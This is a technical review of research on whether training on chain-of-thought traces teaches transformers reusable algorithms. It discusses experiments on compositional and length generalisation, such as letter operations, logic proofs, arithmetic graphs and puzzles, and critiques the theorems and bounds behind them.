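Malach proved that for every efficiently computable function, there are traces from which a linear predictor can learn that function. In the proof, as in the one for transformers, each written token acts as one gate in a circuit, and such circuits can compute anything a computer can compute efficiently. If the traces give the output of every gate, learning each gate is a simple classification problem with known, efficient solutions.

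The theorem still leaves someone with the difficult work of producing the traces. Malach proposes measuring this work by length complexity, the number of intermediate tokens a model needs to learn a task. Shorter traces can make each step harder to learn. In the hidden-parity task with 32 relevant bits, combining four values at a time instead of two cuts the number of steps from 31 to 11, but the first step then has 635,376 possible groups of positions instead of 2,016 pairs.

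Malach also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using traces that spelled out the multiplication algorithm. The network got 96.9% of held-out products exactly right. GPT-4, which had no such training, scored 5.3% in an earlier study. The held-out problems used numbers of the same length as those in training, so the test did not show whether the network could multiply longer numbers.

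Malach's linear predictor is a serious reason not to treat good performance after training on traces as proof that a model has found an algorithm. It has separate weights for every position in the text, so it can learn each gate without any rule that connects them. It works for one input length and would need new weights for another. Such a model could write perfect traces in distribution and still have no procedure for inputs of every size.

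The objection is weaker when a model generalises beyond its traces. A finite set of worked sums fits countless rules besides column addition (the quus argument). The person who wrote the traces supplied steps only for particular inputs, so the network and its training determined which rule the model applied to new ones. The choice of network can matter even for lengths seen in training. When Malach trained a transformer with 70 million parameters on the same kind of traces, it got only 72% of individual digits right, though its smaller size may be the reason.

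A model could also use an algorithm without having invented it, just as a child does after learning column addition from a teacher. The objection matters more for claims that chain-of-thought training lets models discover methods nobody showed them.

### A faster method than the teacher's

Two theoretical studies of linear regression bear on such claims. The prompt contains data points, and the model has to find the weights w\* that generated them. A standard method is gradient descent, which starts with a guess w₀ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

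wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ gₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient of the error and αₜ is the step size. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer without a trace can at best perform one such step. When it trains on traces that list successive guesses, it learns to perform many. In that case, it imitates its teacher.

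Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, added a second stage. The transformer first learned from gradient-descent traces, as before. It then wrote its own sequence of guesses, and training scored each guess by its distance from the true weights. Cai and Cao proved that the resulting guesses come close to those of the heavy-ball method:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ gₜ + βₜ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁).

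The heavy-ball method's extra term keeps the guess moving in the direction of its last step, so the method reaches a good solution in fewer steps than gradient descent. None of the training traces used this method, so a model trained on traces is not always limited to the procedure in them.

Several features of the setting make this discovery easier. The network can read all its earlier guesses, so it can easily get the difference between the last two. Cai and Cao also restrict the starting weights, keep part of the network fixed, and choose data for which the heavy-ball method is faster than gradient descent. The two methods are equally fast in the setting that Huang and colleagues studied, so a network there would have gained no speed by learning the heavy-ball method.

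The trainer still provided a lot of help. The second stage used the correct weights as the target for every written guess, which rewards getting close early and provides much more information than a single score for the final answer. That stage also started from a model that had already learned gradient descent.

The theorem covers only short chains. The network's design fixes the maximum number of steps before training, and under the theorem, this number can grow only slowly with the number of weights to be found. Going from a thousand weights to a trillion would raise the maximum by only about 40%. The transformer found a better update rule than its teacher's, but the proof does not show that it could keep applying that rule for more steps than it was trained on.

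## Experiments on new combinations of known steps

If training on traces teaches a model a reusable step, the model should be able to use that step in combinations that never appeared in training. In experiments that test this, accuracy has ranged from 0.01% to nearly perfect, and most of the difference seems to come from the training data.

### Two facts in a row

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each fact links two entities, as in "France, capital, Paris". A two-step problem chains two facts. Given "France, capital, mayor", the model has to find Paris and then its mayor. They trained a direct-answer model to output only the mayor, and a chain-of-thought model to write "Paris" first, so its trace was a single token.

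Training included every fact on its own, but the two-step training problems used only 95% of them. The test problems combined the remaining 5%. Yao and colleagues state that these problems used pairs of relations that never occurred together in training.

The direct-answer model eventually solved new problems with familiar relation pairs, but only long after it had fitted its training data. It made no progress on unseen pairs, even after millions of updates. A model of the same design trained with traces solved familiar pairs nearly perfectly within about 4,000 updates, and it also learned to solve unseen pairs almost perfectly. This matches the contrast Pengmei and colleagues found on chains of two relations.

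A likely explanation is that a direct-answer model has to look up both facts in one pass through its layers. The lower layers find Paris, so the fact about its mayor has to be stored in the higher layers. Training only pushes the network to store a fact there if some training problem uses it as the second step, and no training problem used the held-out facts that way. A model that writes "Paris" first can look up the mayor in a new pass, as it would any single fact.

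To check this, Yao and colleagues translated the vectors at each layer into the token the network would predict if it stopped there. They also swapped in activations from other inputs to see which activations affected the result. In the model with traces, the middle entity was readable from layer 3 of 8 on familiar pairs and from layer 5 on unseen pairs. In the direct-answer model it was readable from layer 5, and only on familiar pairs.

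They suggest that finding the middle entity earlier leaves more layers for the second step. This matters little for a model that writes the entity down and begins a new pass, and a two-layer model also learned the task with traces. A more informative result is that the second step used the written entity and the second relation but not the original entity or the first relation. A general lookup step would work this way, while a heuristic that links whole problems to answers would also use the original entity and the first relation.

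The researchers also put errors into the two-step training traces of a two-layer model. Replacing the final entity with a random one had little effect when fewer than 20% of the traces were changed, but larger shares reduced accuracy on both familiar and unseen pairs. Replacing both the middle and final entities did much more damage, even at 5% or 10%. The single facts in the training data stayed correct, which may partly explain why some wrong answers had little effect.

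### Complete and incomplete traces

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, asked how detailed a trace needs to be. Their tests use problem sizes between those in training, although they describe the tests as new compound tasks. One task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list. In 3 1 4 2 5, one such subsequence is 3 4 5, so the answer is 3. They trained models on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested them on lists of 10. Another task is to count the routes to a position when some positions are blocked. In the third, the pretrained model Phi-3.5-mini learned to recover equations from data and use them to calculate new values.

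| Task | Direct answers, trained sizes | Direct answers, new size | Traces, trained sizes | Traces, new size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Counting routes | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Equations, easier version | 49% | 13% | 95% | 91% |
| Equations, harder version | 39% | 2% | 100% | 96% |

The abstract calls the direct-answer models nearly perfect in distribution, but this is true only on the subsequence task. More training data did not solve their problem with new sizes, where accuracy levelled off even with up to ten million examples.

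Part of the gap comes from extra information in the traces. A trace for a list of 16 numbers gives the best length found so far after each number, so after the tenth it contains the answer for the first ten. The training data with traces therefore included answers for every size up to 16, while the direct-answer data included them only for sizes 4 and 16. Training the direct-answer models on lists of every size up to 16 would have made the comparison fairer. This objection applies less clearly to the equations, where the gap was even larger.

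Wang and colleagues varied the level of detail in the training traces by deleting steps at random, keeping 30%, 50% or 70% of them. Accuracy on new sizes fell as they deleted more steps. With 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, accuracy was roughly 55% to 75% with complete traces and below 40% with less complete ones. They conclude that finer steps generalise better. But random deletion leaves gaps in unpredictable places, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the harm of missing steps than for the advantage of small steps over consistently larger ones.

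Repeating the information each step needs right next to that step also raised accuracy. In the harder equation task, accuracy on the new size was 95% with this repetition and 13% without it. But without it, the model also got only 44% right on the sizes it had trained on, so the repetition helped it learn those sizes too.

### Two operations on letters

Zhao and colleagues came to a much more negative conclusion. They trained transformers from scratch on four-letter strings and two operations. F1 is ROT13, the cipher with a shift of 13, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 turns it into PPLA. When a problem asks for F1 and then F2, the trace gives the string after the first operation and the operation still to be done:

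APPL F1 F2 → NCCY F2 → CCYN

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the model on three of the four ordered pairs of two operations (F1F2, F2F1 and F2F2) and tested it on the fourth, F1F1. Accuracy was 100% on the trained pairs and 0.01% on F1F1. F1 is ROT13, which restores the original string when applied twice, so the correct response to APPL F1 F1 is NCCY and then APPL. The model always got the first step right but almost always got the final answer wrong. They explain that the model followed the most similar trained pair, F1F2, which would give CCYN. The results were the same when they held out F2F2 instead.

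A model trained only on F1F2 and tested on F2F1 made the opposite error, giving the right answer every time but with a wrong trace. This can happen because the two operations give the same result in either order. For APPL, the trace should contain PPLA, and a model that follows the trained order writes NCCY instead, but both orders end in CCYN.

This property also creates an easy shortcut in the experiment with three training pairs. F1F2 and F2F1 always give the same answer, so the training data contain only two mappings from string to answer. A model could solve every training problem with the rule "if F1 appears anywhere, apply ROT13 once and move one letter to the end; otherwise move two letters", but this rule gives CCYN for APPL F1 F1.

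To see whether this explained the failure, Zhao and colleagues replaced ROT13 with string reversal, which gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after moving a letter. The models still got only 7% to 9% of responses fully right when they were tested on one operation applied twice after training on the other three pairs, so the shortcut is not the whole explanation.

In two harder tests, the problems included an operation that never appeared in training, and accuracy was 0%. This is not evidence against the model having learned an algorithm, because nobody could work out what an operation such as F2 means without seeing an example.

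Models trained on four-letter strings also got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model wrote a four-letter answer. Nothing in the training data indicated that the length could vary. Performance improved when the researchers packed the training text in a way that exposed the model to a range of lengths.

The models had failed on new pairs, but they quickly learned a new pair when it made up only 0.015% of the examples in further training. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But a model that already knew both operations, and only needed to learn that they could occur together, would also recover quickly. One could distinguish these explanations by training the model on one new pair and testing it on another.

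Models trained from scratch failed in similar ways across sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, also failed after fine-tuning. Both scored 100% on the pairs of operations they were trained on, but on a new pair LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on pairs, both also scored 0% when asked to apply just one operation.

The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples counting repeats. With so much practice on so few patterns, the models may have learned to carry out familiar pairs of operations whatever the prompt asked for. Their failure shows that pretraining was not enough for them to succeed after this kind of fine-tuning, but they may have been able to combine operations before it.

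### A bound that cannot predict failure

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Let R_test be the expected loss on the test distribution, R̂_train the average loss on n training examples, B the largest possible loss, and Δ the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

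The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once Δ passes one half, because 2BΔ alone is then larger than B. If a test uses only pairs absent from training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, so the bound allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%. The bound has the same value for Yao and colleagues' unseen pairs, which models with traces solved.

A tighter proof would not fix the argument. The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the loss lies between 0 and B, but BΔ still equals B when Δ is 1. More generally, an upper bound on error can guarantee that a model will succeed but not that it will fail, because even a large bound is compatible with no error. Yao and colleagues' theory has a similar weakness. It uses an upper bound, derived from a different measure of distance, to explain why direct-answer models fail on unseen pairs.

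A separate problem is that Zhao and colleagues derive the last term of their bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only to a model chosen without looking at the training examples. A trained model is fitted to those examples and could have a low training loss because it memorised them. A valid bound would also have to account for how many different functions the network could fit, as Liang and colleagues' step-by-step bound does.

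According to a second theorem, the probability of success falls exponentially as a task becomes more novel. The proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies that probability by a factor below 1. This assumption already contains the decline, so the theorem doesn't show that transformers behave this way.

### Objections to the study

The software engineer Sean Goedecke criticised the study in a blog post. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, makes four objections:

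- Applying fixed operations to letters is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one that isn't working.
- A model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about models with 1, 10 or 100 billion.
- The study does not compare the models with people, who also rely on templates and do worse outside their field.
- It does not define the "real" reasoning that the models are supposed to lack.

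The same failures appeared in models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the objection about size largely no longer applies, but the other three still do. The fine-tuned models learned the same rigid traces as the small ones, with no opportunity to notice a mistake and try something else, so their results may not carry over to reasoning models.

The objection about computation is weaker when the question is whether models learn algorithms or heuristics. A test of algorithms should measure whether a model can carry out a fixed procedure on new inputs, and simple letter operations make every step easy to check. Goedecke is right that the results do not support broad claims about genuine reasoning, but they do show that a model can write perfect traces on in-distribution problems without learning to combine the operations in those traces.

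### Why the results differ

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that studies of new combinations disagree largely because researchers divide the combinations between training and testing differently. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80% of their sequences of two to six functions and tested them on the rest.

In one version, each of six functions replaced letters according to its own random table, so no two sequences had the same overall effect. Direct-answer models scored 0% on new sequences of every length, while models with traces were nearly perfect. For sequences of two functions, 24 training pairs were enough.

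In another version, the functions were ordinary string operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Direct-answer models scored 70% to 100% in some tests of this version because different sequences of operations often produce the same output. For example, sorting a string and then keeping its vowels gives the same result as doing these steps in the opposite order. A model can then answer a "new" sequence by using a mapping it has already learned.

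Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence and varied it directly. On sequences of six functions, direct-answer models scored 0.4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 78% when all did. Equivalent sequences also led models with traces to write wrong steps before right answers, as in Zhao and colleagues' test with the order reversed. With the random letter tables, the share of fully correct traces equaled the share of correct answers.

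Accuracy also depended on which positions and orderings of the functions the training sequences covered. A function may appear often in training but rarely in first place, or rarely after a particular other function. For both kinds of model, accuracy fell as the functions' positions differed more between training and testing. With the random tables, accuracy still fell when the researchers controlled for the number of distinct training sequences.

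These results give a way to compare the studies, along with an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which one of five string operations appeared in training only by itself, never in a longer sequence.

| Experiment with traces | Operations | Single steps in training | Pretrained | What the trace records | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of two facts | 200 relations | Yes | No | Middle entity | Nearly perfect |
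| Random letter tables | 6 | No | No | String after each function | Nearly perfect |
| Five string operations | 5 | Yes | Yes | String and remaining operations | 94% to nearly 100% at three steps |
| ROT13 and shift, from scratch | 2 | No | No | String and remaining operation | 0.01% |
| ROT13 and shift, fine-tuned | 2 | No | Yes | String and remaining operation | 8.5% and 0.01% |

The results in the table rule out some simple explanations. Pretraining is not necessary for success, since two of the successful experiments trained models from scratch, and it is not sufficient, since both fine-tuned models failed. A complete written state is not sufficient either, because Zhao and colleagues' traces recorded everything the next step needed and models trained on them still failed. Single-step examples are not necessary, because the models trained on random letter tables succeeded without them.

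Single-step examples may still help pretrained models. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), models combined three skills in string tasks with 82% accuracy after training only on traces for separate skills. Changing the format of the traces to make them easier to join raised this to 87%. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the operations only in pairs, so the models may have learned to associate each operation with its usual partner.

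The number of operations is the most plausible explanation for the largest differences. With two operations and three training pairs, the model can easily learn a separate rule for each pair. With six functions and 24 pairs, learning the six functions is simpler than learning 24 rules. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) found a similar effect of variety on parity tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, models with traces became nearly perfect on held-out tasks, while models without traces stayed close to chance.

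The choice of training combinations matters as well as their number. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) found that a model trained on 50 random combinations did poorly on combinations of only a few functions, while a model trained on the basic functions did poorly on combinations of four or five.

The experiments show that traces can let a model reuse known steps in new combinations where direct-answer models fail, but that training on correct traces does not guarantee this. The role of variety is still a conjecture because the studies also differ in other ways. For example, Zhao and colleagues' main tests repeated an operation, as in F1F1, whereas Pruthi and colleagues never used a function twice in a sequence. One could test the conjecture by repeating Zhao and colleagues' experiment with two to six non-commuting operations, a fixed amount of training data,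 and held-out pairs both with and without a repeated operation.

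## Experiments on problems longer than those in training

If a model has learned a reusable step, it should be able to apply that step more times than any training problem required. In most experiments that test this, models trained on chain-of-thought traces solve longer problems than direct-answer models do. But their accuracy also falls as problems get longer, and on some logic problems they do worse than direct-answer models.

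### Chains of string operations

Liang and colleagues tested their theory on Atom-Task, a set of problems about strings of six Greek letters. The five operations reverse a string, swap letters in fixed pairs, double every letter, remove adjacent repeats, or move the first letter to the end. Doubling, for example, turns αβ into ααββ. Each step of a trace gives the string before the operation, the string after it, and the remaining operations.

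They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, on 1,666 three-step problems and tested it on chains of three to nine steps. Other versions trained on single steps or on a mixture of three-step and five-step problems. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total. The results are averages over three random seeds:

| Training problems | Output | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
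|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Trace | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Trace | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | Trace | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| One step | Answer only | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | Answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | Answer only | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

The direct-answer model trained on three-step problems had not fully learned even those, so some of its failure on nine-step problems isn't due to their length. But this doesn't explain the whole decline. If solving a nine-step problem were as hard as solving three separate three-step problems, the model would have solved 44% of the nine-step problems instead of 5.1%.

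### How reliable each step stays

The model with traces also did worse on long chains than its three-step score suggests. If p is the per-step accuracy and stays constant, then p³ = 0.993, so p is about 0.998. The predicted accuracy at nine steps is

p⁹ = (p³)³ = 0.993³ ≈ 0.98.

The observed accuracy of 79.3% implies an average error rate of 2.5% per step, up from about 0.2% on three-step problems. The 0.2% estimate is based on only about ten wrong answers in 1,500 attempts, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the increase. Even if the true three-step accuracy were 98.5%, a constant error rate would predict 96% accuracy at nine steps.

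Accuracy declined gradually as chains grew longer. If the early steps of a long chain are as reliable as those of a short one, each added step was right 98.2% of the time between three and five steps, 96.4% between five and seven, and 94.4% between seven and nine. Sinha and colleagues found a similar drop in per-step accuracy when models kept a running total.

Longer strings may explain part of this decline. If each operation is equally likely at every step, about 10% of three-step problems and 43% of nine-step problems contain two doublings of the string with no removal of repeats in between. Reversing a string four times as long takes more copying, so even a model with the right procedure would make more errors. Comparing steps on strings of equal length would show how much of the decline remains.

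The length of the training chains also seems to matter. The model trained on three-step and five-step problems scored 97.9% at five steps. If its error rate per step had stayed constant, it would have scored 96% at nine steps, but it scored 90.4%. For the model trained on single steps, a constant rate predicts 77% at nine steps, but it scored 22.3%. This shortfall is much larger, although both models were trained on about the same number of steps. Training on individual steps was therefore not enough to make them reliable in a chain, though the longer training chains probably also contained longer strings, which may explain some of the difference.

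Liang and colleagues also tested longer chains on the models trained on one operation only by itself and on the others in chains of up to five steps. With traces, accuracy at nine steps ranged from 66.7% when the operation trained by itself was doubling to 87.1% when it was reversal. Direct-answer models scored 3.4% and 5.5% in those cases, respectively.

Doubling gave the lowest accuracy at every test length. This fits the string-length explanation, because holding out doubling also removed the longest strings from the training chains.

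The researchers then shortened the traces by leaving out each step's input string and the list of remaining operations. The model had to work out how far it had got in the original list to find the next operation. Average accuracy fell by only 1.3 points at three steps and 2.3 points at five, both lengths in the training data. At seven steps, it fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. An incomplete state can therefore reduce accuracy much more just beyond the training lengths than at those lengths.

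### Logic problems on which traces hurt

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found a case where traces made generalisation worse. They introduced PITA, a collection of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combine true-or-false variables with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". The model has to decide whether a statement always holds, as "p implies (p or q)" does.

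A trace in PITA is a proof search written in the proof-checking language Lean. It records each move and what remains to be proved, and goes back to an earlier point when an attempt fails. If every reasonable move fails, the trace ends with the verdict "false". The models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length in their family, and tested on statements with longer proofs.

The researchers compared families of statements by depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different states in the proof search, and breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. They compare broad, shallow families to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters on pigeonhole problems and 32 billion on the others:

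| Family | Shape | Direct answers | Traces | Traces with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "implies" | Broad, fairly shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether an item is in a list | Very narrow | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, very deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Pigeonhole problems rely on the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. In PITA, each pigeon may use only certain holes and the statement mentions only certain pairs, so the statement can be false. Traces lowered accuracy on these problems by as much as 50 points. The same reversal between broad and deep problems appeared in two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

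Many of these failures were traces that reached the 32,000-token limit without a verdict, which Tong and colleagues counted as errors. Nearly half the pigeonhole traces had no verdict. About 72% of the verdicts in the rest were right, still below the direct-answer model's 83.4%. Missing verdicts therefore account for most of the gap, though the unfinished problems may have been the hardest.

The pigeonhole family contains about 51,000 statements and a billion tokens, or roughly 20,000 tokens per statement. The test used the half with longer proofs, so many correct traces probably came close to the limit. Some may have exceeded it, and on those problems even a model that followed the search procedure perfectly would fail. A missing verdict is therefore weaker evidence against the model having learned an algorithm than a wrong step is.

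The direct-answer model's success isn't good evidence for an algorithm either. All 51,000 statements come from only 36 sets of conditions, with the brackets placed in every possible way. Moving the brackets can change the length of the proof search but not the verdict. A model could therefore do well by recognising conditions from training and recalling their verdicts. Deciding whether an item is in a list also takes only one comparison per entry. Attention can make these comparisons in parallel, even when the written proof has to go through the entries one by one.

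The raw scores also need correcting because the proportion of true statements changed between training and testing. On pigeonhole problems, 86.8% of the test statements were false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored higher than both models. When true and false statements count equally, the direct-answer model scores 90.5% and the model with traces scores between 34% and 59%, so the reversal remains. The second score is a range because records of which statements got no verdict are missing.

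Among statements with only "implies", 99% were true in the training set but only 14% in the test set. When true and false statements are weighted equally, the advantage of traces shrinks from 42 points to between 7 and 11.

Traces also give a model more information during training than verdicts do, which could explain their advantage on broad families. To test this, Tong and colleagues took models that had already trained on proofs and continued training them in two ways. One copy learned to give the verdict immediately, while the other kept writing proofs. Both received about the same number of additional training tokens. On statements with only "implies", the median accuracy was 30% for direct verdicts and 57% for traces. Direct verdicts still did better on the narrow families. The advantage on broad families therefore seems to depend on writing the trace at test time.

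But a correct verdict did not always come from a valid trace. The researchers used Lean to check a 7-billion-parameter model's traces on 100 longer problems from each family. On statements with only "implies", the model gave 59 correct verdicts, but only 23 of them followed a trace that was correct throughout. It declared 37 statements proved but gave a valid proof for only one. On statements where all connectives were allowed, 72 of its 86 correct verdicts followed a correct trace. The model therefore often failed to carry out the written procedure on the family where traces raised accuracy most.

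Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simpler task, where a one-layer transformer had to decide whether one symbol comes before another on the same chain. As the number of chains grew, direct-answer models generalised worse to larger distances, while models with traces stayed accurate. But doubling the network's width let direct-answer models learn chains twice as long, while models with traces could learn chains only about 1.4 times as long. They attribute this difference to the difficulty of finding a weak signal in a long text.

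The good generalisation with traces in this task is less impressive than it looks, because the network can succeed without applying any step more often than in training. Each trace lists the whole chain, and the network has no position encoding, so it cannot detect the order of the earlier symbols. To this network, every test problem is the same as some training problem with its symbols rearranged.

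### Arithmetic on larger graphs

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses networks of equations as problems. Some variables have given values, and the others depend on earlier variables through addition, subtraction and multiplication. All results are remainders after division by 23. For example, if a = 20, b = 6 and c = a + b, then c = 3. A model solves a problem only if it gets every variable right.

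The researchers trained transformers from scratch on problems with up to 32 variables and tested them on problems with up to 128. Models that answered directly solved only small problems, even within the training range. Other models used chain-of-thought traces that, for each variable, repeated its equation, filled in the known values and gave the result. These models were nearly perfect up to 32 variables, and the best ones still did well at 40, but accuracy then fell rapidly.

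Random errors at a constant rate would not cause such a fall. A model that solved 99% of problems with 32 variables would still solve 96% of those with 128. Position encoding was part of the cause, since only models without it reached 40 variables, and the others failed as soon as problems exceeded the training range. Some models also copied the right equations but got the values wrong, so they had learned the form of the procedure, but their arithmetic became unreliable.

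Altabaa and colleagues then built a network that solved problems with up to 128 variables almost perfectly without writing a trace. It combined four mechanisms:

- The network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the number of passes grows with the depth of the problem.
- Training checks the values after every pass. The given values must be right after one pass, the variables that depend directly on them after two, and so on.
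- After each pass, the network turns its internal state into definite symbols and uses those symbols as the input to the next pass.
- During training, the researchers corrupt some of the stored values, so the network learns to correct mistakes.

Without the conversion to symbols, accuracy slowly declined on larger problems, probably because small numerical errors built up. A written trace also turns each result into a symbol, so the conversion alone does not explain why the recurrent network did better. The network updated its values in place and handled all the variables at one depth in the same pass, while a trace adds text for every variable and leaves the old text in the context.

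The researchers found that a two-layer version handled addition in three steps. The first layer copies the names of the variables in an equation, the second finds their values in earlier equations, and a feedforward network adds them. These steps work for a problem of any size, which is much better evidence that the model learned an algorithm than accuracy alone.

The comparison shows that training can find a solution that extends to problems four times the size of those in training when the network's design closely matches the algorithm. It doesn't show that recurrent networks are generally better at learning algorithms, because the researchers designed the symbols for this task, supplied the correct values for every pass and set the number of passes to suit each problem. They also selected the best configuration of each type of model.

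### Puzzles of increasing size

In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and tested them at sizes 8 to 10. At each step, the model received the current state and the goal, wrote the next state, and then continued from its own output. The training examples came from the shortest possible solutions.

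The best model was a pretrained version of T5 with 60 million parameters. It did well only on Block World, where the player moves blocks between stacks:

| Puzzle | New puzzles, sizes 1 to 7 | Sizes 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Block World | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.1% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

Mannem and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the puzzles. In Block World, checking a move requires looking only at the top of a stack, and the number of moves grows in proportion to the size of the puzzle. In River Crossing, whether a move is legal can depend on everyone's position. The Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs, so even a small error rate would usually ruin the solution.

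However, compounding errors cannot explain the failure on small puzzles. The model failed on every Tower of Hanoi test puzzle with two or more discs, although two discs take only three moves. The training and test sets together contained only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, so the model may have had too few examples to learn the rule. In Checkers Jumping, it solved only puzzles that started in the goal position. The scores of about 0% on larger sizes are therefore weak evidence about length generalisation, because the models had not learned those three puzzles at any size.

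Block World does provide a test. Its solutions average 5.9 moves at sizes 1 to 7 and 8.7 at sizes 8 to 10, so a constant error rate per move would reduce accuracy only from 97% to about 96%. Accuracy actually fell to 81%, so individual steps must again have become less reliable. But accuracy was still 75% at size 10, so the model had not simply memorised puzzles of the training sizes.

GPT-2, which is twice as large as this version of T5, solved 21% to 25% of the smaller Block World puzzles and none of the larger ones. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 did worse because it reads the current state before the goal, so its representation of the state cannot depend on the goal. A simple test would be to put the goal first.

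### Traces that keep only the latest state

In the puzzle experiments, each prediction depended only on the current state and the goal, but a model writing an ordinary trace can also read every earlier state. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a format called an inductive scratchpad, which hides those earlier states. If Q is the question and s[i] is the state after step i, the model learns a single rule g:

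s[i + 1] = g(Q, s[i]).

The model still writes a sequence of states, but when it produces a new one, a mask blocks attention to everything except the question and the latest state. The researchers also renumber the positions as if the latest state came directly after the question, so the network's input has the same form at the fiftieth step as at the second.

They tested this format on graphs of 24 points, where the model had to decide whether two points lie on the same loop. The trace starts at one point and follows the links until it reaches the other point or returns to the start. Training problems took 6 steps and test problems took 12, but both had the same number of points and links, so the test questions weren't longer.

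Models with ordinary traces were perfect on the training distribution but failed on the 12-step problems, while models with inductive scratchpads generalised to them. A likely reason is that every training trace had the same length, so a model with access to the whole trace could learn to stop after six steps instead of checking whether it had arrived. A model with access only to its current point has no record of how many steps it has taken, so it cannot use this shortcut.

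Inductive scratchpads also helped on parity and addition, where the question itself gets longer. Models trained on parity problems of up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random seed. For addition, Abbe and colleagues used two formats:

- With random spaces between the digits, models trained on up to 10 digits generalised to 18. The spaces expose the model to a wider range of positions during training.
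- With random extra tokens in the input and a state that shifts the numbers after each step, models trained on up to 4 digits generalised to 26. Shifting brings the next digits to be added to a predictable place.

These gains required unusual input formats, so hiding the earlier states is not enough alone. The model still has to find the right digits in a longer question, which is the same problem that position markers address, but it no longer has to search a growing trace for the latest value. Yang and colleagues' models likewise generalised well when they saw only the current subproblem.

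The drawback is that the latest state must contain everything the next step needs apart from the question, so the format's designer supplies part of the algorithm.

### Supervising the state without writing it

Another approach, used in *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026), trains a transformer to represent the correct state of a problem internally. Small added networks predict the exact state from the transformer's activations after each operation, and training penalises errors in these predictions as well as in the final answer. The method is called canonical-state supervision because every possible state has one standard description.

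They tested the method on two tasks. In Folding, the model has to work out where the holes will be after someone folds a sheet of paper and punches through it. In GridShift, it tracks labels as the rows and columns of a grid move. Training problems had one to four operations, and the longer test problems had five to eight. Gokul and Meher compared models with and without state supervision, using either absolute position encodings or rotary encoding:

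| Position encoding | State supervision | Folding, 5 to 8 operations | GridShift, 5 to 8 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Absolute | Yes | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Rotary | No | 65.1% | 57.5% |
| Rotary | Yes | 66.7% | 59.8% |

Almost all of the gain in handling more operations came from rotary encoding. State supervision, which is credited in the abstract with this ability, added only about two points. In a separate comparison with five seeds, it added nothing for a model with 3.5 million parameters but 8.2 points for one with 26 million, so it might help larger models more. Neither method solved the problem of sheets and grids larger than those in training. Accuracy on Folding with larger sheets stayed between 17% and 20% in all four conditions.

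Gokul and Meher also trained models to predict random, shuffled or scrambled states, and they argue that these models' poor results prove the need for exact states. On GridShift problems with both more operations and a larger grid than in training, these models scored 3% to 5%, while the full method scored 22.5%. But a model with rotary encoding and no state supervision scored 22.4% on the same problems, so the comparison provides almost no evidence that exact states helped.

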